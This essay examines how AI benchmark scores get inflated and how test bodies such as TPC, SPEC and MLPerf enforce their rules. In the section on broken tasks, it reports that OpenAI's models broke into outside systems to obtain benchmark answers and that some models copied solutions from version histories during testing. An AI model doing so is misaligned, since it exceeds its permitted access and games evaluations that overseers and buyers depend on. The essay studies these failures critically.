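Buyers mostly use scores to compare models, so the harm from gaming depends on whether it changes the models' ranking or only their scores. The ranking changes when one developer games the test much more than another. Researchers can check for this by making a new test of the same kind and seeing whether the ranking stays the same.

### A rebuilt test that kept the order

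By 2019, researchers had competed on the ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, adjusting their models after seeing how they scored on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test to find out how much of the progress was real. They collected new photographs from roughly the same period on Flickr, the website that supplied the originals. Paid online workers checked the labels under the original instructions. The team tested dozens of models on 10,000 of the new images and ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures.

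Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which was about as much as the field had gained in five years, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Models that scored 80% and 75% on the old images would therefore score about 69% and 63% on the new ones, and the better model's lead would grow slightly. AlexNet came 64th on both tests.

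The later models lost the least accuracy on the new images, even though their designers had seen the most results from the old ones. If researchers had fitted their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest new photographs, the models recovered almost all their original accuracy. A lower score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless the two tests are equally difficult.

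The ranking was less reliable at the top. The model ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth came first. These two models were only 0.4 points apart on the old test and both scored 72.2% on the new one, so neither test could show which was better.

### Why Hardt trusts rankings more than scores

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt uses results like these to argue that rankings, rather than scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has tiny images in only ten categories. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same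 order as on ImageNet.

This would explain how the field made progress despite ignoring the statisticians' advice to lock test data away. Researchers could still tell which of two designs was better, even if both scores were too high.

Hardt doubts that the argument carries over to language models. In the ImageNet experiments, each design learned from the same data and did one task. Language model developers choose their own training data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on that kind of test.

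Language model leaderboards also have to combine results from many tasks. Hardt notes that adding weak models to some popular leaderboards can change the order of the strongest models. Suppose a leaderboard has three tasks and ranks models by the average share of rivals they beat. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. Two weaker models then enter. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A. A still scores 2/3, because it beats all its rivals on two tasks and none on the third. B now beats two of its three rivals on each of the first two tasks and all three on the third, so it scores 7/9 and takes first place, even though neither A nor B has changed.

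Hardt's last worry is that models are becoming too capable for people to grade. Developers can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections can help, but he writes that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers marked by people.

### What happens when every model gets the same practice

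In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured how much it matters when developers prepare a model for a type of question without showing it the actual test. A developer might, for example, add multiple-choice exercises to the training text or choose the mixture of text that produces the best benchmark scores.

The team does not consider this cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

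The team tested 56 models on MMLU, a knowledge test, and GSM8K, an arithmetic test. Among models that took the same amount of computing to train, those trained after November 2023 beat the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, which shrank the gap to about half a point on both tests.

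Leaked answers probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the team checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability. When the team listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, apparently because they had become better at multiple choice.

The extra training also changed how model families ranked. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 and of Pythia, a family of research models that did no better than chance. Afterwards, no family was better than the others for the same amount of computing.

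Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the same remedy on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. To compare two rankings, they used a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ equals 1 when two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs of models. Without extra training, the average τ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After each model had trained on practice questions for the benchmark in question, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Unequal practice could therefore account for about half of the original disagreement.

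The order of today's best models may be less stable than these figures suggest. The largest model in the experiment was 200 times the size of the smallest, so many pairs were easy to rank. The method also requires practice questions, which many newer benchmarks do not supply, and retraining, which some commercial developers make hard for outsiders to do. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way around the lack of practice questions. It needs only one worked example and further training on the benchmark's own questions, and it also made the rankings on two mathematics tests more similar.

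Giving every model equal practice before a test shows how good each could become with further training. That ranking is useful to a hospital that plans to retrain a model on its own records. The ordinary score matters more if the hospital will use the model as sold, because prior practice is a real benefit when the hospital's work resembles the test, although skill at multiple choice will rarely help a doctor.

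### A twin of an arithmetic test

Equal practice does not show whether a model has memorised the answers to a particular test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for signs of this by creating GSM1k, a new test designed to match GSM8K. The team worked at Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers. Human writers produced GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from a language model, and the company kept them private.

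The team took care not to make the new test harder than the old one. They asked people to pick out one new problem from a set with four old ones, and people succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was probably no harder.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems, but the drop varied greatly between model families. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most models from the French company Mistral did worse. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did too, to a lesser extent. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both tests.

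Unequal drops like these can change a ranking. Phi-2 lost 6 points, so a rival with an uninflated score could have trailed it by 5 points on the old test and still been the better model. The team also tested some little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. The researchers concluded that these models ranked high mainly because of gaming.

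Phi-2's old score overstated its ability, but the model still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

Contamination explains only part of the inflation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data and showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of its reasoning, and the Scale AI team suspects that this grading revealed the correct steps.

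*The Contamination Paradox* gives a reason why leaked questions sometimes have little effect on scores. A model memorises a test if it is large enough to store the answers and if memorising them noticeably helps it predict its training text. When that text is enormous and includes only a few test questions, memorising them may barely help, so the model may not do it.

The leading models may have done well because their developers removed test questions from the training data, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. The Scale AI team leans towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for inflation. The result therefore does not rule out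 inflated scores from leading developers on harder tests, where a few extra points matter more.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write their own questions and vote on the responses, so developers cannot memorise the answers but can still learn what voters like. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test several unreleased models under disguised names, then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. No university laboratory tested models this way, and the researchers believe that only certain developers knew they could.

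Singh and colleagues say in one passage that simulated tests of ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but in another they put the gain from 20 versions at about 50 points. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions cannot lower the best score. By Arena's formula, a 50-point lead means that about 57% of voters prefer the higher-scoring model, and a 100-point lead means that about 64% do.

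The team also ran a small experiment on Arena, entering two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. A developer that could publish only the higher-scoring copy would still have gained four places. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

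Luck alone probably cannot produce a gain of 50 or 100 points. A margin of error of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 10, so by the earlier calculation, choosing the best of 27 equally good models raises the score by about 20 points on average. A larger gain requires versions that voters like to different degrees. If a developer releases the version that voters like best, its customers also get some benefit, so the gain is partly real.

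Access to Arena's data is a separate advantage. When a developer's model takes part in a comparison, the developer can often collect the user's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received about 30% between them. To measure the data's effect, the team trained versions of a model on equal amounts of material and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automatic test that closely predicts Arena results. The added Arena data helped little on other tasks. These results are good evidence that developers could game Arena, but they do not show that Google or OpenAI trained on the data this way.

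Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study because Arena seemed to show one of those models to voters too rarely. After Cohere complained in November 2024, Arena's operators published a policy that promised to show all models at a consistent rate. In early 2025, some models from Google and OpenAI still appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from the start-up Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%.

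The operators denied treating anyone unfairly. They said they tried to honour every developer's request for testing and published scores only for models that developers released. That reply does not address the advantage of testing 27 models before choosing which to release. New votes after the release would gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of tuning a model to voters' tastes.

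In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models. The Verge reported that the version on Arena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were updating their rules to prevent a repeat. The public version later ranked far lower. The original score may have accurately measured what voters thought of the experimental model, but it did not measure the one that customers could use.

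### Broken tasks and remembered answers

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty tasks and contamination can make each other worse. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

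OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of those reviewed, the grading tests required details that the task had not mentioned. For example, one task's tests would pass only if the programmer had created a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report did not name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

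A faulty task on its own makes a model look worse than it is, the opposite effect of gaming, but these faults gave an advantage to any model that had memorised the human fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the project's later history.

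The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which leaves 418 sound ones out of 500. If nobody could solve the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A weaker model that solved 390 of the sound tasks and had memorised the answers to 31 of the faulty ones would score 84.2% and rank above the perfect programmer.

None of this proves that a developer cheated, since the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI found signs of contamination in its own model as well as in Anthropic's and Google's. It also found such signs in SWE-bench Pro, the Scale AI test it recommended instead, but they were rarer there, and no model could reproduce a complete human fix.

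The recommendation lasted less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026. According to Ganhotra, five engineers had reviewed each suspect task before OpenAI declared about 30% of the public tasks broken. By then CAIS had also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI noted that the best model had already scored 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of them had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some may have had vague instructions that it happened to interpret correctly, and it may have memorised the answers to others. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own SWE-bench Pro scores that spring, but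 published the scores anyway.

Models could also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. This differs from contamination because the answers need not have been in the training data.

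OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models, while under test, broke into outside systems to get the answers to a benchmark. An evaluator therefore has to check how a model reached its answers, even when everyone involved in the test is honest.

OpenAI competes on the same tests that it recommends and abandons. The Decoder suggested in February that a contaminated benchmark could make rivals look better, which would give OpenAI a reason to retire it. The evidence against SWE-bench Verified is still strong, since it includes OpenAI's own model. But OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the ranking to see how many models would change places.

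### Which uses of scores survive

If every model's score is too high or too low by a similar amount, as on ImageNet, people can still use the scores to choose between models, but not to tell whether a model reaches the level of performance they need. A hospital that can tolerate errors in 10% of cases should not rely on a benchmark score of 90%, and a regulator that applies a rule above a fixed score may apply it to the wrong models.

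Even when inflation differs between models, a large lead is informative. On GSM8K the drops ranged from nothing to about 8 points, so a lead of 15 points would have survived, while a lead of 3 might not. On Arena, the private trials could explain a gap of 20 points but not one of 150. Buyers can use these scores to draw up a generous shortlist, provided the tested model is the one on sale. If it is not, as with Llama 4, the score is useless to them until someone tests the public version.

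Measuring progress over time is riskier, because newer models have usually had more practice at the popular tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best scores for a given amount of computing before and after November 2023. Giving the models equal practice reduced the apparent improvement to about a sixth of its original size. The raw scores would have badly misled an investor who used them to judge how fast developers were learning to build better models, but not someone who only wanted a model that could answer multiple-choice questions.

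Faulty tasks distort rankings most near the top of the scale. If a sixth of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 60% is still very probably better than one that scores 30%, but the order of models above 80% may depend on which answers they have memorised. Governments that test for dangerous abilities have the opposite concern from buyers, because a broken task can hide an ability that a model has. OpenAI gave this as a reason for cleaning up the original SWE-bench. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on the cleaned-up version, up from 16% on the original.

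## Whether rules and audits can keep a shared test honest

A fresh test can expose gaming, but by then buyers may have relied on the inflated scores for months. Some people in the computer industry therefore argue that a benchmark brings stability only if someone enforces its rules. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) compares benchmarks with laws, which need police and courts even when they are well drafted. Shanley was writing for the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a group of hardware and software companies that has run tests of database systems since the late 1980s. We can use its long history to test the argument before applying it to AI.

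### Database makers without a referee

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began letting clerks and customers update central records directly, for instance through cash machines. Vendors competed to show that their systems could handle the most transactions per second. In a typical test transaction, a customer withdrew money, and the database updated the records for the account, the teller and the branch and added a line to a history file.

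A popular test called TP1, which began inside IBM, left out the network and the people typing at terminals, so it produced inflated figures. It was also poorly defined, and nobody supervised it. Shanley reports that the press and customers did not much trust the results, and that vendors felt their rivals' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

In April 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray published a better test, DebitCredit, in a trade magazine. Vendors had to include the network and terminals, report the five-year cost of the system, and complete 95% of transactions in under a second. The database also had to grow with the speed the vendor claimed. As DeWitt and Levine (2008) explain in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, a system that claimed 100 transactions per second needed 10 million customer accounts, and one that claimed 1,000 needed 100 million. Without this rule, a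 vendor could have shrunk the database to fit in the computer's fast memory.

The better test did not stop the inflated claims. Vendors often dropped its key requirements to improve their results, and industry analysts whom Shanley cites said the situation got worse. From 1985 to 1988, companies advertised scores from TP1, DebitCredit or their own interpretations of either. Experts praised the test's design, but no one had the authority to decide whether a company had run it properly.

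### How the council learned to enforce its rules

In August 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC. The following year it published TPC-A, a revised version of DebitCredit. The TPC required any company that announced a result to publish a full disclosure report containing its test data, and recommended an independent audit but did not require one. Gray had introduced both practices in a 1987 test at the computer maker Tandem, according to a history on the TPC website.

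Disclosure allowed rivals to find faults in one another's results, and they began complaining as soon as the first results appeared. But the council had no procedure for deciding who was right. During 1990 and 1991 it gave that job to its technical advisory board, which investigates each challenge and makes a recommendation. The full council then debates the recommendation and votes. If the council finds a serious breach, it removes the result from the official list.

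By then dozens of companies were running the tests, and some were making advertising claims that went well beyond their results. In June 1991 the council adopted fair-use rules requiring publicity to be accurate and suitably complete. It has since ordered companies to retract claims and fined them for major violations. Shanley concedes that many journalists and customers still thought the council was too lenient.

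None of these rules covered a vendor that built a feature just for the test. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consultancy, accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database software solely to inflate its TPC-A results. The consultancy said a typical customer would not use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention such features. Shanley thinks this defence had some merit. The council never formally decided whether the accusation was true.

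Instead, the TPC changed its rules in September 1993 to ban "benchmark specials", products or features designed mainly to improve a test result, with no matching benefit in real use. The ban took effect in June 1994. By October, Oracle had withdrawn all its results for TPC-A and TPC-B, a simpler version of TPC-A without the network and terminals, rather than test its option against the new rule. The withdrawal is evidence that the rule had an effect, but not that Oracle had built a benchmark special.

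In late 1993 the council also decided that a certified auditor must approve every result before publication. An auditor who catches an inflated result at that stage prevents the vendor from gaining by it, while a later challenge can't undo all the damage. Suppose an inflated result brings a vendor $1 million a month in extra sales. If a rival's challenge succeeds after six months, the vendor has already gained $6 million, so only a larger fine would make inflating the result unprofitable.

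### What enforcement achieved

The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second, and the highest ever was 3,692, a 111-fold increase. Shanley says that real performance did not improve that much. Hardware and software did get faster, and vendors fixed faults that the test had exposed. But the first systems were badly tuned, and vendors learned from one another how to play "the benchmarking game".

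The published prices suggest that the increase also came from testing a more expensive system. The first system cost about $840,000, or $25,500 for each transaction per second. The record-breaking system cost about $18 million, or $4,873 for each transaction per second. It was 21 times as expensive, while performance per dollar had improved only about fivefold. A buyer with a fixed budget could work this out because the council required vendors to publish prices alongside speeds.

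Vendors manipulated the prices too. Morgan (2004) recounts in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon* that when the council made them include the cost of users' terminals, some created special, surprisingly cheap terminals. Later, on a newer test called TPC-C, vendors applied discounts of up to 40% or 50% that ordinary customers could rarely get. In response, the council agreed on rules that would make vendors show the discount on each component and use the price for a single purchase.

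The main account of this history, Shanley's, is the council's own, and the other detailed account, by DeWitt and Levine, also comes from insiders. Both men worked at Microsoft, which sells database software, and Levine had represented Tandem on the council. The two accounts do not always agree. Shanley gives the highest TPC-B result as 2,025 transactions per second, while DeWitt and Levine write that vendors had reached 10,000 by 1995.

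They also differ on how well auditing works. Shanley calls the auditing system very effective. DeWitt and Levine wrote in 2008 that rumours of benchmark specials were still common and that customers essentially never matched the vendors' results. The vendors may have used specials or been better at tuning their own products. Outsiders had trouble finding out which, because every major database vendor except IBM required them to get permission before publishing test results.

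DeWitt and Levine credit the council's first two tests with ending the "wild west" of DebitCredit claims. But they add that competition became no calmer, because credible results made winning more valuable. Sun, a computer maker, kept a team of engineers just to tune Oracle's software for its machines. The council's record therefore supports the claim that an enforced test can settle disputes and gives some support to the claim that it helps buyers, but it is evidence against the hope that honest scores will reduce rivalry.

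Enforcement also did not solve the problem of tests steering what vendors worked on. Some of the steering was useful. For example, Sybase let customers store a whole transaction inside the database, which replaced four exchanges of messages with one, and its competitors had to copy the idea to keep up. The council's tests also exposed many faults in the way databases recover from a crash. But TPC-A and TPC-B did not measure the complex queries that managers use to analyse a business, and for about ten years the main vendors neglected them. Teradata, which specialised in such queries, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses.

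### How SPEC handles tricks in compilers

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests of computer processors, has relied less on auditors. Its tests are programs that a vendor must translate into instructions for its processor, using software called a compiler. A vendor can score much higher by tuning the compiler to the test programs.

SPEC met this problem in its first set of tests, published in 1989. One of the ten programs, matrix300, spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, several companies bought or developed special compiler technology for it. On one IBM computer, an improved compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster but had almost no effect on eight of the other programs. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so with ten programs a ninefold gain on one of them multiplies the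 score by

9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25

A customer might see a 25% higher score and get no benefit on other software. SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992.

A similar case arose more than thirty years later. In 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to speed that program up in a way that had little use elsewhere. SPEC stopped publishing new results that relied on this trick, but left the old ones online with a warning. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* puts the number of affected results at about 2,600 and reports that an internal SPEC audit led to the discovery.

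The trick seems to have raised Intel's results by less than 10%, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. Even a 5% rise in a ten-program score would mean that the one affected program ran about 63% faster. The trick was in compilers from 2022 and 2023, and SPEC added its warning only after Intel had removed the trick from a newer version. By then, buyers had probably been comparing the inflated scores for a year or more.

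In November 2026 SPEC replaced that set of tests with a new one. Its *CPU 2026 Run and Reporting Rules* state that SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes testers are honest. SPEC encourages testers to submit results for review by other members, but testers may publish without review. Any member can then demand the full record of a published result, and the tester has ten working days to supply it.

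The new rules include a practical way to identify a benchmark special. A compiler technique normally passes if it speeds up at least one independently written program in real use by more than 1.75%. The tester compares the median of ten runs using the technique with the median of ten runs without it. A technique counts as a special if it works by recognising a test program's name or depends on information available only from the test. If a technique meets both the speed criterion and the description of a special, or neither, SPEC looks at further evidence.

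An AI evaluator could adopt the same idea by requiring developers to show that a training method that raises their benchmark score also helps on fresh questions of the same kind, like those Scale AI wrote to match the GSM8K arithmetic test. SPEC's threshold would be too lenient. A technique that made a test program 60% faster could pass by making one other program 2% faster, although most of the gain in the score would be misleading.

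### MLPerf and its jury of rivals

MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf speed tests, is the closest thing in AI to the database council. In the main division of MLPerf's inference tests, every company runs an equivalent model and must reach a set accuracy. The score therefore measures how fast a company's chips and software run the model. It doesn't measure which developer's model is most capable.

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes the tricks that the organisers ban and how they check for them. A company could save its answers and reuse them when a question repeats, so the organisers time the system on both repeated and unique questions. A system that is much faster on the repeated questions has probably stored answers. A known number, called a seed, determines the order of the questions, so a company could also prepare for that order. The organisers therefore repeat the test with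 other seeds.

The first round produced about 180 results in the main division. Reviewers found about 40 problems, some of them misreadings of the rules, and the organisers released 166 results. Automatic checks caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to review the submissions by hand. This is good evidence that checking matters even when most companies mean to follow the rules.

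A full audit takes longer, at least four hours and up to several days by Jiang's estimate in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022). The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, inspects the machine and tries to reproduce the score, usually to within 2%. The auditor can also ask the company to remove a small part of the model. A system that really runs the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed, while one that returns stored answers would still do well. For phones, *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes independent audits of every result. The auditors reset the phone to its factory state and accept the result if their own figure is within 5%.

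MLPerf relies on competitors to do much of the checking. Its submission rules require each company to review at least one other company's entry and allow it to file objections. If discussion doesn't resolve an objection, the companies vote, and each may vote on its own case. The organisers defend this by arguing that the votes of the company's rivals balance its own interest. A two-thirds majority can exclude an entry it judges deceptive.

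Rivals have the expertise to spot a trick and a strong reason to report it, but less reason to object to a trick they all use. They also keep their deliberations and votes confidential, so a buyer cannot check how they reached a decision. The process also takes time, since companies register at least eight weeks before the deadline and publication follows almost four weeks after it.

MLCommons has also tried to address the problem raised by Oracle's defence, that a company can follow every written rule and still defeat the purpose of the test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a contest in which a "spirit jury" can disqualify an entry that violates the spirit of the benchmark. As a rule of thumb, an entry is acceptable if it would do something reasonable on a new task without further engineering. The jury can respond to tricks that nobody foresaw, but entrants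 cannot always predict what it will allow.

### Hidden questions and what scores reveal

MLPerf's inference tests can use public data because every company runs the same model. A benchmark that compares different models needs more protection because each developer chooses its own training data. The obvious remedy is to hide the questions, as in the common task method.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could dispute the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them, and OpenAI's engineers could find the broken tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Wohnig and colleagues point out that with a private test such as Scale AI's SEAL, everyone has to trust the owner to choose fair questions, find the errors and keep the test up to date.

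Hidden questions can also leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. Wohnig and colleagues warn that the questions may then end up in the training data of the developer's next model. A capable model may also search for the answers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into outside systems during a test.

A developer can learn about a hidden test without seeing any of it, simply by submitting many answers and watching the scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set will score close to 50%, with a standard error of half a point. The developer keeps every set that scores above 50% and reverses all the answers in every set that scores below it, so that each set is now slightly better than chance. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the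 1,000 sets. The chance that the vote is right is about

Φ(0.8 × √(1,000/10,000)) ≈ 0.60

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and 0.8 is the average distance of a normal variable from its mean, in standard deviations. The developer would score about 60% without knowing anything about the subject, and would still score 50% on new questions.

Contest organisers usually respond by limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a method with a mathematical guarantee. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by at least a fixed amount, and otherwise repeats the old score. If that amount is two points in the example above, a random set would have to beat 50% by four standard errors. The chance that any of the 1,000 sets does so is about 3%, so the developer would almost always see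 50% for every set and learn nothing it could use.

The guarantee limits how far the displayed score can stray from the true performance of the team's best submission. With n questions, Blum and Hardt's limit is proportional to 1/n^(1/3). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves the limit to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness to the method. With eight times as many questions, the original limit would fall by half and the improved one by about 56%.

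Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that succeeds when the test is small, and suggests that organisers publish an estimate from random resamples of the test data instead of the direct score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder copes well with many submissions from one account but may not cope with many accounts. On Arena, where Meta tested 27 versions under disguised names, the Ladder would have limited what Meta learned only if the operators had treated all 27 as one team's attempts.

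The method also hides real progress smaller than the set amount. On a test with 500 tasks, where a lead of two points may be luck, this would matter little to buyers. But the Ladder offers no protection against contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will beat its previous best by a wide margin and the leaderboard will display the new score.

### Outsiders who run the test

When an independent firm runs the test, a developer cannot choose a favourable harness or leave out bad results. The firm has to pay for computing and staff, however, and may seek income from the developers, as Arena does. Arena's private trials also favoured the developers that knew about them. Wohnig and colleagues add that platforms like Arena do not verify voters' identities, which leaves them open to automated voting.

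The database council instead had vendors run and pay for the tests and certified auditors check them. This spares the referee much of the expense, so it would suit AI tests that need a lot of computing, though the auditor would have to examine the harness as closely as the score.

Outside testing also fails if the developer submits a model that nobody can buy, as Meta did with Llama 4. MLPerf requires any system in its "available" category to be on sale or for rent, and at least one outside customer must already have received or rented it. A company may enter an unreleased system as a "preview", but it must later submit the released version and do at least as well, allowing for noise. Otherwise, MLPerf marks the preview result invalid. A similar rule on Arena would have forced Meta to enter the public version of its model or lose the score.

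### Questions that change

Another way to limit contamination is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench, a test for language models, does this every month and publishes the questions after use. Wohnig and colleagues accept that this slows contamination but note that the test depends on one team's willingness to continue. New questions may also become predictable. Models tested in different months answer different questions, so a higher score in June than in May may only mean that June's questions were easier.

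*Dynabench* (2021) describes a more aggressive approach to testing language systems. On its platform, people interact with a leading model and try to write questions that it gets wrong. Those questions form the next round of the test, and developers can also use them to train better models. Each new round of writing starts from the best model available at that point.

This takes more work as models improve. In the later rounds of ANLI, an earlier project of this kind, workers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts, so they would have to write more than 10,000 questions to collect 1,000. In another project, each valid question took longer to write when the model was stronger, and people also did worse on the questions. A question that both models and people get wrong may be unfair or badly worded.

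There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that such rounds will keep producing better models. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied a process that alternates between collecting data and fitting a model to it. They proved that the model improves at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds.

A toy example, much simpler than their proof, illustrates how a process like this can get stuck. Suppose a small model can learn only two of three types of question. The first model learns types A and B, so people write questions of type C. The next model learns B and C but forgets A, so people write more questions of type A. The model after that learns A and C but forgets B. Each new model fixes the latest weakness but still fails a third of all questions.

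Shirali and colleagues also analysed a design that arranges the rounds of data collection and model fitting in a hierarchy. It guarantees strictly more progress than the simple sequence but is much more complicated to run. Simulations on two popular datasets supported their analysis, which shows that progress can stall, but not that it must. The analysis concerns tests that people build around the current model's mistakes. A test that adds new questions regardless of what current models get wrong would avoid this problem, but not the expense.

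### Sitting an exam under supervision

Wohnig and colleagues want to combine several of these protections, as school and university exams do. In their ideal system, every model answers secret questions in the same sealed computing environment, and the organisers record everything it does. They replace some questions after each round and publish the old ones for inspection. People from several institutions share control. A prototype called PeerBench implements parts of this plan.

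On PeerBench, anyone who writes a test first publishes a digital fingerprint of its questions and scoring rule. If the writer later changes either one, the fingerprint no longer matches. Writers and reviewers also put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2, and the test then counts towards a model's score with a weight of

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

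where q is the average rating and ρ is the writer's reputation. A newcomer with no reputation whose test gets a rating of 1 receives a weight of 0.7. A writer with a reputation of 200 whose test gets a rating of 0 receives 0.6, nearly as much for a worse test. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which discourages sabotage but may also discourage a reviewer from pointing out a fault that everyone else has missed.

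Supervision would stop a developer from choosing its own harness, and secret questions would make memorisation much harder. But someone has to pay for the questions, the supervision and the computing. Wohnig and colleagues suggest using modest entry fees and public money, and having an existing body such as MLCommons or NIST, the US standards agency, host the test. Researchers would also get slower feedback than from a public leaderboard, so the plan keeps old questions available for practice.

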